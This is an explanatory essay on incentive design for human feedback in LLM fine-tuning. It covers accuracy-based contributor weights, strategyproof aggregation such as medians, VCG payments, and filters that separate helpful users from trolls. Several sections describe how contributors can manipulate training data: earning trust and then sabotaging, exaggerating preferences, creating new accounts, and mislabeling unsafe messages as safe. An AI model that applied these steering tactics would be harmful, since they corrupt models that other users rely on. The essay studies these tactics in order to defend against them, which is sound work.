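A platform can reward accuracy with influence as well as money. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a rule that works in rounds, perhaps one a week. Contributors look at pairs of answers and report the probability that answer A is the better one. The platform averages the reports, counting each in proportion to the contributor's current weight, and trains the model on the result with DPO. It then releases the model, learns which answers users preferred, and updates each weight:

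new weight = old weight × (1 − α × mean squared error)

The error on a pair is the gap between the report and the outcome, which is 1 if users preferred A and 0 if they preferred B. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and α sets how severe the penalty is. If α is 0.5, there is one pair, and users prefer A, someone who reported 0.9 keeps 0.995 of their weight and someone who reported 0.5 keeps 0.875. Weights never rise, but the average depends on their relative sizes, so people gain influence when their weights fall more slowly than others'.

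### Why honesty keeps the most weight

Squared error gives a proper scoring rule, so an honest report keeps it lowest on average. Someone who thinks A has a 70% chance of being preferred expects a squared error of 0.21 from saying so and 0.30 from reporting 100%. In general,

expected squared error = (report − belief)² + belief × (1 − belief)

The contributor controls only the first part, which is zero for an honest report. Since weight falls linearly as the error grows, an honest report also keeps the most weight on average. Each new weight is a multiple of the old one, so a lie today reduces expected weight in every later round.

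Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, had already proved this for forecasters in general, so Hao and Duan's contribution is mainly to apply it to language models. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also showed that forecasters do best by reporting honestly if the error measure comes from a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, but that using the absolute difference between report and outcome rewards exaggeration.

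### Regret against the best contributor

Hao and Duan measure the platform's performance by its regret, which is its total squared error over T rounds minus that of the best single contributor, whom the platform can identify only in hindsight.

Suppose one contributor in ten always knows the outcome and the other nine always report 50%. When the right answer is 1, a plain average of their reports is 0.55, which gives a squared error of about 0.20. This error is the same every round, so regret reaches about 203 after 1,000 rounds and 810 after 4,000. Under Hao and Duan's rule, with the α they recommend, regret reaches about 31 and 62 over the same numbers of rounds. It grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds only double it.

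The proof follows the sum of everyone's weights. Whenever the weighted average does badly, the people with most of the weight must have done badly too, so the sum shrinks. But the sum can never fall below the best contributor's own weight, which limits how often this can happen. With N contributors, the argument gives

regret ≤ (ln N)/α + 9αT/8

A large α lets luck change the weights too much, while a small one makes it take too long to find the best contributor. The best compromise is α = (2/3)√(2 ln N / T), which gives a regret of at most 3√(T ln N / 2).

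This guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With ten contributors and 100 weekly rounds, or about two years, it limits the average error to within 0.32 of the best contributor's, whereas always reporting 50% gives an error of 0.25. The rule may do much better than its guarantee, as it does in the example. A platform that learns outcomes quickly could also update more often.

The best single contributor can also be a poor standard. Suppose one person is right 80% of the time and ten others are right 70% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, and all of them report their confidence honestly. Over a long enough run, the rule gives almost all the weight to the first person, so the platform picks the right answer 80% of the time. An equal-weight average would favour the right answer 93% of the time, but it would look worse when measured by regret, because its averages are too close to 50%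 and its squared error is therefore slightly higher (0.17 compared with 0.16). A platform could correct this by moving the averages further from 50%.

### Simulated contributors

Hao and Duan tested their rule only on simulated contributors, using a task based on summaries of Reddit posts. They generated both the contributors' preferences and the users' choices at random. The rule's average regret fell towards zero as the number of rounds grew, while the average regret from plain averaging or taking the median did not. This confirms the mathematics but can't show whether the rule makes real contributors more honest.

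In further simulations in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), the most accurate of five contributors had over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. But that contributor's reports were always within 0.1 of the truth, while the next best contributor's were off by about 0.5, no better than reporting 50% every time. Real contributors would be much harder to tell apart. When the platform could hear from only one contributor per round, the most accurate contributor's share of the weight came close to 80% after 2,500 rounds.

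The same paper used the rule to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to classify a radio channel as busy or idle. The rule beat five alternatives, but the contributors' reports came from an existing dataset of radio measurements, so the result isn't evidence about people either.

### Total weight or relative weight

Hao and Duan assume that contributors want to maximize their own weight, summed over all rounds. This is an odd goal, because doubling everyone's weight changes nobody's influence. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) assumes instead that contributors care about their share of the weight, and shows that the same rule then rewards lying.

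Suppose three contributors have equal weights and α is 0.5. One thinks there is a 50% chance that users prefer A, and the other two report 0%. If users do prefer A, the other two lose half their weight, so whatever weight the first contributor keeps is a larger share of the total. This gives the first contributor a reason to report more than 50%. The best report is about 53%, but it raises the expected share by only about 0.02 percentage points more than an honest 50% would, so few people would bother to work it out.

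Freeman and colleagues' rule removes even this temptation by comparing each person with the group:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own error − weighted average error))

Here η plays the role of α. The shares always add up to 1, and each person's share falls linearly as their own error grows. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) uses this linearity as a general method for getting honest reports. With K contributors, regret is at most 2√(T ln K), slightly better than Hao and Duan's bound.

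Freeman and colleagues also tested their rule on forecasts from a public contest to predict American football games. In the 2018–19 season, 302 people predicted all 267 games. The new rule was almost exactly as accurate as the standard one, so protecting against lying seems to reduce accuracy very little. But the forecasts came from a contest with its own leaderboard, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to the new rule.

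Their proof covers people who think only about the next round. People who plan further ahead can still gain by lying, though the gains are negligible in Freeman and colleagues' examples. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) describes a related rule that limits how much such people would exaggerate, and this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) presents a rule that completely removes the incentive to lie. For each past round, the rule picks one contributor at random and may give them a penalty point, with a probability that rises with the size of their error. The platform then follows whoever has the fewest points. With N contributors over T rounds, regret grows roughly with √(TN) instead of √(T ln N), which is about 12 times as much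 for 1,000 contributors, ignoring constants. Most platforms seem better off with the simpler rules, since people gain so little by lying under them.

A bigger problem is that many contributors want something other than weight. Roughgarden and Schrijvers note that weather forecasters who serve the public sometimes report a 5% chance of rain as 25% because people dislike being surprised by rain. With ten contributors and 1,000 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.045. Exaggerating from 70% to 100% on every pair in a round then reduces a contributor's weight by only about 0.4%. That won't deter someone who wants to push the model in a particular direction, and losing weight in the last round has no consequences.

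The rule also does little to encourage effort. If reading a pair moves a contributor's belief from 50% to 70%, reading every pair in a round saves them only about 0.2% of their weight. A platform could tie pay to weight, but the amounts would have to be large to motivate careful reading.

### What users' later choices measure

The rule requires data on which of two answers users preferred, but people using a chatbot normally see only one. A platform would have to show both answers to some users, or guess their preference from ratings and follow-up questions.

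If the platform can learn the users' choices for every pair, it's unclear why it needs the contributors, since it could train on those choices directly. The 2026 paper gives a good reason for its own setting, where traffic and radio signals change from minute to minute. A platform there needs reports immediately and can check them later, for example against data from nearly 40,000 sensors in California's roads. By then the outcome is too old to help predict traffic, but it still shows which contributors were accurate. Hao and Duan say that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no such check. Preferences between chatbot answers also change more slowly, so old outcomes would remain good training data. The rule makes more sense for a platform that learns a small sample of outcomes and uses them to decide whom to trust on the rest.

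Users may also prefer the wrong answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fluent wrong answers and long answers among the things people mistakenly favour. In the lawyer example, 80% of users might choose the fluent answer that misstates the law. If the lawyer notices the mistake and gives that answer a 10% chance of being better, the expected squared error, measured against users' choices, is 0.65. Reporting 80% reduces it to 0.16.

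Hao and Duan's model treats a contributor's own preference as the same as their forecast of what users will prefer, so it doesn't cover an expert who knows better than the users. For that expert the two differ, and the rule rewards the forecast. That may suit a company that wants a popular product, but it wastes the expert's knowledge. Rewarding the forecast is also a choice about whose judgement counts, and Coyne observes that developers' technical reports often don't explain such choices.

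Random mistakes in the outcomes do less damage. If the platform records the wrong outcome with probability ε, the best report is at most ε away from the contributor's true belief, and average regret rises by at most 2ε. But this result from the 2026 paper requires the mistakes to be unrelated, and a preference for fluent answers pushes many outcomes in the same direction.

A platform can estimate reliability from the labels themselves, without using outcomes. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) does this, then gives more weight in DPO training to pairs on which reliable contributors agree. However, Hao and Duan prove that people can game a common family of such estimates by siding with the majority, the same problem that peer prediction has with experts.

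### Accuracy on easy items

Giving each person a single weight assumes that someone who is accurate on most pairs is also accurate on the difficult ones. Suppose 90% of pairs are easy. A generalist is 95% sure of the easy pairs and 50% sure of the rest, while a specialist is 90% sure of every pair, and both are right as often as they expect. The generalist's average squared error is 0.068 and the specialist's is 0.09. After 1,000 rounds with α at 0.045, the generalist has about 2.7 times the specialist's weight, even on the hard pairs, where the generalist is only guessing.

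Giving each contributor a separate weight for each subject would help, and there is some evidence that this is needed, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that contributors' consistency varies between domains. But each weight would then be based on fewer outcomes. The platform also has to sort the pairs by difficulty as well as subject, or it will use contributors' accuracy on easy medical questions to set their weight on hard ones.

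### Trust earned and then misused

A hostile contributor can be accurate for months to gain influence. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that the idea that someone can benefit from building a misleading reputation comes from the economics of repeated games.

Suppose an attacker is 90% sure of every pair, reports honestly on 95% of them, and reports the opposite with complete certainty on the other 5%. The attacker's average squared error is about 0.13. An honest contributor who is 70% sure of every pair has an error of 0.21, so the attacker keeps gaining weight relative to that person while sabotaging the model. An equally knowledgeable honest expert has an error of 0.09 and gains weight relative to the attacker, but with α at 0.045 it takes about 376 rounds, or about seven years at one round a week, for the attacker's weight to fall to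 half the expert's. A larger α would reduce the attacker's weight faster, but it would also penalize honest people more for bad luck.

Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, proved that a standard rule for giving more weight to accurate contributors can't resist a malicious expert who adapts to what has happened so far, though an adaptive version of the rule does better.

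Resnick and Sami proposed a more direct defence in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008). Their system tracks how much each person's ratings have improved or worsened its predictions. It then limits that person's influence on the next item, so that they can't add more error than they have already removed, plus a small allowance. If someone's past ratings have reduced the total error by 3, their next rating can add at most slightly more than 3.

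This limits each person's net damage, but it treats all errors alike. An attacker could build up credit by rating recipes accurately and then use it to submit bad ratings of medical advice, leaving the total error unchanged and the model more dangerous. Counting errors on sensitive subjects more heavily would reduce this problem. The limit also covers only a rating's immediate effect on a prediction, but a bad label can affect a language model long after training.

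An attacker who has lost the platform's trust may come back under a new name. Under Hao and Duan's rule, with α at 0.045, an honest contributor who is 70% sure of every pair has a weight of about 0.39 after 100 rounds. A new account that started at 1, as everyone did in the first round, would have 2.6 times that contributor's influence. The platform therefore has to start newcomers at a lower weight, as the 2026 paper assumes in its analysis of late arrivals.

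That makes good newcomers wait for influence. If an established contributor has ten times a newcomer's weight and an average squared error 0.1 higher, the newcomer could take up to about 510 rounds to overtake them under the 2026 paper's formula. Resnick and Sami proved that losing some honest information is unavoidable, because a system can't at first tell an informed newcomer from someone guessing at random. The system must discard more of that information if it has to withstand more fake accounts.

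## Contributors who misreport to steer the model

A contributor may be able to gain influence by exaggerating, without first earning the platform's trust. Suppose five people are asked how warm a chatbot's tone should be on a scale from 0 to 1, and their true preferences are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. If the last person reports 1.0 instead of 0.7, the mean rises from 0.48 to 0.54, which is closer to what that person wants, while the median stays at 0.5.

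Under the median, the last person can't do better than tell the truth. Any report above 0.5 leaves the median unchanged, and any report below 0.5 moves it further from 0.7. The same reasoning applies to the other four, so the median is strategyproof, meaning no one gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. This holds as long as people prefer results closer to their own ideal.

If all five learn to exaggerate when the platform averages their reports, the two who want less warmth report 0, the two who want more report 1, and the mean is 0.5. Nobody has gained much, but the platform's data now shows a group split between extremes, even though most of its members have moderate views.

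### Exaggerating with simple choices

Contributors can also exaggerate through preference labels, even though each label only says which answer is better. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the stronger someone's preference, the more consistently they pick the preferred answer. They pick it 73% of the time if its score is 1 point higher, and 95% of the time if its score is 3 points higher. Someone who mildly prefers warm answers can therefore appear to prefer them strongly by picking the warm one every time. Asking the same question twice won't expose this, because the exaggerator's labels always match, while those of an honest person with a 1-point preference match only 61% of the time.

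Contributors can also vote down a rival to the answer they prefer. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as acting strategically once they understand how the platform combines their labels. It cites Siththaranjan and colleagues, who found that ordinary RLHF implicitly ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often each option beats the others.

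Suppose three contributors prefer B to A to C, two prefer A to B to C, and everyone compares all three pairs. B wins eight comparisons, A wins seven and C wins none. If the two supporters of A claim that C is better than B, B's wins fall to six and A has the most.

### What one contributor can do

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied how much damage contributors can do by misreporting their preferences in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume that each answer has measurable traits, and that a contributor's reward for an answer is the sum of those traits, weighted by how much that contributor values each one. The platform estimates everyone's weights from their labels and looks for the model with the highest average reward.

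In one of their examples, one contributor cares only about one trait, say detail, and another only about a second, say warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for warmth. With honest labels, A's total reward is 1 and B's is 0.75, so the platform chooses A. But the first contributor can label as if they disliked warmth, with a weight of −1. That cuts A's apparent total to 0.5 and leaves B's at 0.75, so the platform chooses B. The first contributor's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other's falls from 0.5 to 0. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method meant to protect whoever is worst off.

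The harm from misreporting can far exceed the misreporter's gain. Suppose nine contributors want only accuracy, each with a weight of 1, and a tenth wants only warmth. Answer A is almost perfectly accurate. Answer B is full of bullet points, which nobody wants, and has 0.01 of warmth. If the tenth contributor claims to value bullet points nine times as much as each of the others values accuracy, B can narrowly win. The nine then lose nearly all the accuracy they could have had, while the tenth gains 0.01 of warmth. In the published abstract, Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that one strategic contributor can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment".

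The proof of that result assumes a method that estimates each person's weights separately and then adds them up. Ordinary RLHF pools the labels, so the tenth contributor supplies only a tenth of them, no matter how strong a preference they pretend to have. If the other nine picked A over B 73% of the time and the tenth always picked B, A would still get 66% of all labels. The result is therefore a stronger warning about methods designed to respect individual differences than about methods that pool labels.

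### The price of a strategyproof rule

A platform can prevent manipulation by using a strategyproof method, in which no contributor gains by misreporting, but this can greatly reduce the total reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k contributors achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward. With ten contributors, that limit is 10%, and collecting more labels doesn't raise it.

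The proof turns the training problem into an election. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if a voting rule can elect any of three or more candidates and no one can manipulate it, it must always follow the same voter. Suppose that voter is one of ten and values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99, while the other nine value B at 1 and A at 0. The rule chooses A, which has a total value of 1, over B, which has a total value of 9.99. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that only chooses between two fixed answers, but everyone may find both answers worthless.

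Following a randomly chosen person doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each of the ten has a different favorite, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all ten value the same compromise at 0.99. The random choice gives a total of 1, while the compromise would give 9.9. Still, if no one's reward is ever negative, following a random person achieves at least 1/k of the best total on average, so no strategyproof rule does better in the worst case than this simple one.

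These cases are extreme. Contributors whose favorites are also acceptable to most other people would lose much less.

### A median of reward functions

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids this limit by making an extra assumption about what the model can do. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes a person's labels most probable.) It works as follows:

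1. Estimate each contributor's weights, with a margin of error.
2. For each trait separately, take the median weight across contributors.
3. Choose the model that does best under the least favorable medians that the margins of error allow.

In the example with ten contributors, nine give bullet points a weight of zero. The median is zero, so the tenth person's lie has no effect.

The extra assumption is that the model can vary each trait independently, for instance becoming warmer without becoming less detailed. The best model then has as much as possible of every trait with a positive median and as little as possible of every trait with a negative one. Someone who wants more warmth gains nothing by exaggerating, because the model is already as warm as possible if the median for warmth is positive, and exaggerating won't make a negative median positive.

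When traits are linked, the median can fail. Suppose the platform must choose between the earlier answers A (0.5 for both traits) and B (0.75 for detail, 0 for warmth), and three people have these weights:

| Contributor | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A scores higher than B when the medians are used, 0.45 to 0.375, but the first person prefers B, 0.75 to 0.70. If that person claims not to care about warmth, the median for warmth falls to 0 and B wins. Real traits are often linked in this way. For example, a more cautious answer is usually longer too.

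Even with independent traits, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can flip the sign of a median. With d traits, n comparisons per contributor and k contributors, and leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible models, the guarantees are

gain from misreporting ≤ √(d/n)

loss of average reward ≤ √(d/k) + k√(d/n)

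Collecting four times as many comparisons from each person halves the possible gain from lying. But those comparisons have to cover every way the model could behave, because a lie might steer it toward any of them. This is a stricter requirement than in most guarantees for RLHF, which need good coverage only of the best model's behavior.

The second formula shows how much data the median may need. With 15 traits and 100 contributors, reducing the last term to 0.1 would take 15 million comparisons from each person. The formula gives an upper limit on the loss, so the actual loss could be far lower, but a guarantee that requires this much data is of little practical use.

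The √(d/k) term also relies on the median weight being close to the mean when there are many contributors, which holds if opinions are spread symmetrically but not if they are lopsided. If 60% of people give a trait a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the mean is 0.34 and the median is −0.1. The median limits the influence of exaggerated weights, but also of sincere strong ones, so the platform would remove a trait that a large minority badly wants because a majority slightly dislikes it. More contributors wouldn't change that.

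### Contributors who want to be selected

Hao and Duan, who assume that contributors want as much weight as possible, reach the opposite conclusion about the median. In their 2024 model, a platform that uses the median gives all the weight to the person whose report it selects. In the opening example, the person who wants 0.7 then gets no weight by reporting honestly, because the platform selects the person who said 0.5.

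Everyone therefore tries to guess where the median will be. If the other four all report 0.9, the fifth contributor has a one in five chance of selection by also reporting 0.9 and no chance by reporting anything else. The same is true of any other number, so the reports can converge on any value, regardless of what people want.

The two results are compatible because they assume contributors have different aims. Someone who will live with the model cares about what it does, and the median suits that person. A paid worker may care more about being chosen, and in Hao and Duan's 2026 paper, contributors can value payment as well as influence. A platform that uses the median should therefore avoid paying or promoting people for being close to it.

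### Charging people for their influence

Payments offer a way to take account of how strongly people feel without rewarding exaggeration. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, everyone states how much each outcome is worth to them, and the platform chooses the one with the highest total. Each party then pays for the loss its report imposes on the others:

payment = others' best total without this party − others' total under the chosen outcome

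Suppose three hospitals share a chatbot that can be brief or cautious. A brief model is worth $60,000 to the first hospital. A cautious one is worth $40,000 to the second and $30,000 to the third. The cautious model wins because its total value is $70,000, compared with $60,000 for the brief one.

| Hospital | Others' best total without it | Others' total under the cautious model | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
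| First | $70,000 | $70,000 | $0 |
| Second | $60,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Third | $60,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |

The first hospital could get the brief model by claiming to value it at $80,000. But it would then pay the $70,000 that the others lost, for something worth $60,000 to it. The second hospital can't reduce its bill by understating its value, since the bill depends only on the others' reports and the outcome.

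The rule fails if one party can pose as two. Suppose the first hospital registers twice and claims $100,000 each time. The brief model wins, and it would still win if either registration alone were removed, so the hospital pays nothing. VCG therefore needs reliable identity checks, and it is also vulnerable to parties that agree to exaggerate.

In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply the rule to groups that share the cost of training one language model, such as hospitals in a city or departments in a company. Each group reports its size and a reward model describing its preferences. Without payments, a group that gives every answer a positive score but prefers some answers to others can always gain by understating its score for its least favorite.

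The researchers' version includes the training penalty for moving too far from the starting model in the others' total. Honest reporting is then each group's best choice, and no honest group ends up worse off than if it received nothing and paid nothing. For common training penalties, any other payment rule that makes honesty the best choice can differ from this one only by an amount that the group's own report doesn't affect. If errors in the reward models shift each score by at most ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its preferences.

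Working out what would have happened without each group requires an extra training run per group. Sun and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce this computation. A platform can compare the final model with versions saved during training, which requires no extra runs but weakens the guarantee of honesty. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may leave the platform owing a group money.

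An experiment tested the rule using Llama 2, with one simulated group that wanted harmless answers and another that wanted funny ones. Without payments, a group gained by inflating its size or exaggerating how far its preferences were from the other group's. With payments, each group did best by reporting honestly in every case. In a second task, about summaries, one group wanted faithfulness and the other wanted general quality. The experiment shows that the calculation works with real reward models, but because the groups were simulated, it doesn't show how people would choose between lying and paying.

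*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the rule to individuals who report probabilities. It begins with an example of how easily one person can manipulate the result. That person thinks answer A has a 60% chance of being the better of two answers, and everyone else thinks the chance is 20%. The platform takes the lowest probability that anyone reports for each answer and rescales the two to add up to 100%. If everyone reports honestly, A gets 33%. If the first person reports 87% instead, A gets 60%, which matches that person's true view however many people disagree.

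Park and colleagues' solution is to choose the result that minimizes everyone's total distance from it, then charge people for the extra distance they impose on others. If the platform measures distance by squared error, it uses the mean. Take the opening example again, and suppose each unit of squared error is worth $1,000 to everyone. Honest reports lead to these charges:

| Warmth wanted | Charge |
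|---|---|
| 0.2 | $19.60 |
| 0.4 | $1.60 |
| 0.5 | $0.10 |
| 0.6 | $3.60 |
| 0.7 | $12.10 |

If the last person reports 1.0, their charge rises by $40.80, while the change in the chatbot's tone is worth only $22.80 to them. Exaggerating would leave them $18 worse off, so the platform can keep using the mean. But people with unusual views pay the most even when they report honestly.

### Who would pay to give feedback

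Hospitals that already pay for a shared model might well accept such charges. The person who wants a warmth of 0.2 might accept the $19.60 too, because without their report the mean would rise to 0.55, which would cost them another $44.10 in dissatisfaction. But the charges only make sense for people who will use the model and care about its tone. An annotator who labels answers for a living would find another job rather than pay them.

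Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charge through taxes, or that AI companies could build it into what they pay contributors. A tax that falls hardest on unusual opinions would be hard to defend. Building the charge into payments is more practical, because a company can pay everyone the same fee and subtract the charge from it without changing anyone's incentives. In the example, a fee of $160 would ensure that none of the five ever owed money. With 1,000 contributors, a fee of $1 would be enough, although each would also have very little to gain from exaggerating.

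However, the fee would attract people who don't care about the outcome. They would do best by reporting what they expect the others to say, as in the simplest form of peer prediction.

Setting the charges also requires knowing how much each outcome is worth to people in money. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) notes that the classical rule requires people to report entire cost functions, but a preference label shows only which of two answers someone considers better. Someone who values the chatbot's tone at more than the assumed $1,000 per unit still has a reason to exaggerate. Kleine Buening and colleagues say payments are often impractical, and Hao and Duan object to the complicated billing.

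### Rules that work like menus

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (August 2026) also assume that people's preferences are weighted sums of traits. They summarize a model by its impact, a list of numbers showing how its choices affect each trait on average. They prove that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it works like a menu. The other contributors' reports determine which impacts are available to a person, and the rule always selects the one that person likes best.

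In the opening example, given the other four reports, the person who wants 0.7 can move the median anywhere between 0.4 and 0.5. An honest report gives a median of 0.5, the closest it can get to 0.7. The same person can move the mean anywhere between 0.34 and 0.54, but an honest report makes the mean 0.48, so they can bring it closer to 0.7 by lying.

This characterization lets a designer test a proposed rule, but it doesn't list all the rules that pass. Economists haven't found such a list even for lotteries over a few fixed options. Wojtowicz and colleagues identify one large family that passes, in which contributors vote separately on each question and an extra vote for an answer never makes the model less likely to choose it. Another version picks a contributor at random for each question and follows that person's choice. The platform can usually train a single model with the same average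 impact instead of a separate model for each person.

Strategyproofness can still reduce total welfare in this paper. In the worst case, following random people can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total, which is worse than Kleine Buening and colleagues' 1/k. There is no lower limit on the fraction because Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to choosing between answers at random, so a person's welfare can be negative. The loss is greatest when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose.

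The researchers then calculated the loss from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators. Across the four datasets, following random people lost only a limited fraction of the best total, because extreme conflicts of that kind didn't arise. This is evidence that the worst case may be rare, though the result depends on how well a short list of traits describes what people want. The calculation also assumed people's recorded choices were honest, so it doesn't measure how often contributors exaggerate.

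Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model trained with ordinary RLHF has the same average impact as answering each question by picking a random contributor and copying their label. RLHF is therefore strategyproof if people always choose the answer they prefer, even slightly, but they always benefit from exaggerating if they choose inconsistently, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. With ten contributors, someone who prefers an answer by 1 can raise its share of the labels by 2.2 percentage points by labeling as if they preferred it by 3.

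In practice, though, a contributor who is told to pick the better answer and does so every time is only following instructions. If everyone does this, their choices don't show how strongly they prefer an answer, so they can't exaggerate that strength. They can exaggerate it if the platform asks how much better an answer is, or infers this from how consistently each person chooses. A platform that suspects its contributors of having an agenda may therefore do better to record only which answer they picked, though it then won't know who feels strongly.

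The guarantee does not cover the Borda example, in which two people gained by claiming that C was better than B, because the platform there used only the top-scoring answer. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, the AI sometimes has to choose between B and C, and the lie makes it choose C more often, which the liars dislike. The guarantee also assumes that users ask the same mix of questions that contributors labeled. It probably applies less the harder a developer trains a model to give only the highest-scoring answer.

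Each contributor's share of influence also has to be independent of what they report. Ordinary RLHF counts labels rather than people, so someone with an agenda can gain influence by labeling more pairs or opening more accounts, without misreporting any preferences.

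## Volunteer feedback and how to tell helpful users from hostile ones

Developers often ask a chatbot's ordinary users to rate an answer or choose between two, and can train on the results, so people can try to steer a model without being hired. Users know what they meant by their own questions, while paid contributors have to guess. However, the platform has no wages to withhold from users, and someone whose account is banned can soon open another. Hostile users don't need pay anyway, because they are motivated by the damage they can do.

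Most of the checks used on paid contributors don't work on volunteers either. As Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators*, users choose their own questions, so a platform can't hide golden questions among them or require anyone to judge the same pair twice. Peer prediction is also hard to use, because usually nobody else has seen the same two answers.

A 2025 study found that feedback from a single ordinary user could durably change a language model. A platform therefore can't assume that feedback from honest users will outweigh feedback from a hostile one.

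### What users' feedback contains

Even friendly feedback is hard to learn from. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied feedback that people give chatbots in passing, such as "Great job!" or a request to add something the answer left out. The conversations came from Chatbot Arena, where people test models against each other, and WildChat, which gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their conversations. In 109 conversations the researchers labeled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback. Most of it was criticism, correction or a rephrased request, and praise was rare.

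Praise was also a poor guide to quality. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers found from reading examples that users tended to praise a model for going along with inappropriate requests. Praised answers followed the worst-written requests of any group in the Arena data but the best-written in the WildChat data, so praise can mean different things on different sites.

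The platform also has to identify which messages contain feedback. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini for this. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Current models would probably do better.

Training on this feedback gave mixed results. When the researchers rewarded praised answers and penalized criticized ones, the small model Vicuna-7B scored about the same on short questions. On a harder set, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the Arena data and to 24.3 with the WildChat data. Another small model, Mistral-7B, mostly improved.

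The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite criticized WildChat answers to address the complaint. Training Vicuna on the rewrites instead of on fresh answers to the same requests raised its score on the short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10, but lowered it on the harder set from 28.0 to 23.4. This is possibly because the harder questions already specify exactly what the user wants, and a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows those instructions less closely.

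### Helpers and trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, made an early attempt to separate honest users from hostile ones. Working at Meta AI, they took messages already labeled as safe or unsafe and simulated users who gave some of them the wrong label. Each type of user has its own error rates:

| Type of user | Messages | Calls a safe message unsafe | Calls an unsafe message safe |
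|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| Troll | Ordinary | 80% | 80% |
| Master troll | Deliberately difficult | 80% | 80% |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | 40% | 40% |
| Safe troll | Both kinds | 0% | 100% |
| Unsafe troll | Both kinds | 100% | 0% |
| Gaslight troll | Difficult and unsafe only | – | 100% |

In each test, half of the users were helpers and half were trolls of one type. A classifier had to learn from 200 labels, about ten from each user, which messages were safe. The lazy type of troll picked a label at random 80% of the time, and half of those guesses were right.

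To find suspicious labels, the researchers trained a classifier on part of the data and compared its predictions with users' labels on the rest. They could then drop either the messages on which the two disagreed or every message from users with too many disagreements.

A user's whole record can separate helpers from trolls better than single labels can. Suppose the classifier is right 75% of the time. It will disagree with 25% of a helper's labels and 65% of an ordinary troll's. Dropping every disputed label removes a quarter of the helpers' labels and still leaves about a third of the trolls'. But if each user supplies ten labels, dropping everyone with five or more disagreements removes about 90% of the trolls and only 8% of the helpers.

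Ju and colleagues' results were more complicated. The table shows the final classifier's error rate, with safe and unsafe messages weighted equally. The last column shows what the error rate would be if the platform knew exactly which labels were wrong.

| Users mixed with helpers | No filter | Drop messages | Drop users | Drop both | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
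| Trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Dropping whole users was no better than dropping messages, and often worse, because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels. Dropping the worst users and then the disputed messages from everyone else worked much better. Every filter slightly increased the error when all the users were honest.

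All of these filters failed against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest that the classifier had no correctly labeled examples of such messages to learn from. Dropping users removed 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages and none of the helpers', yet the error rose from 21% to 38%. The results may be fragile because there were only 200 labels to train on. The failure still matters because a user who praises a chatbot for answering a harmful request behaves much like a gaslight troll.

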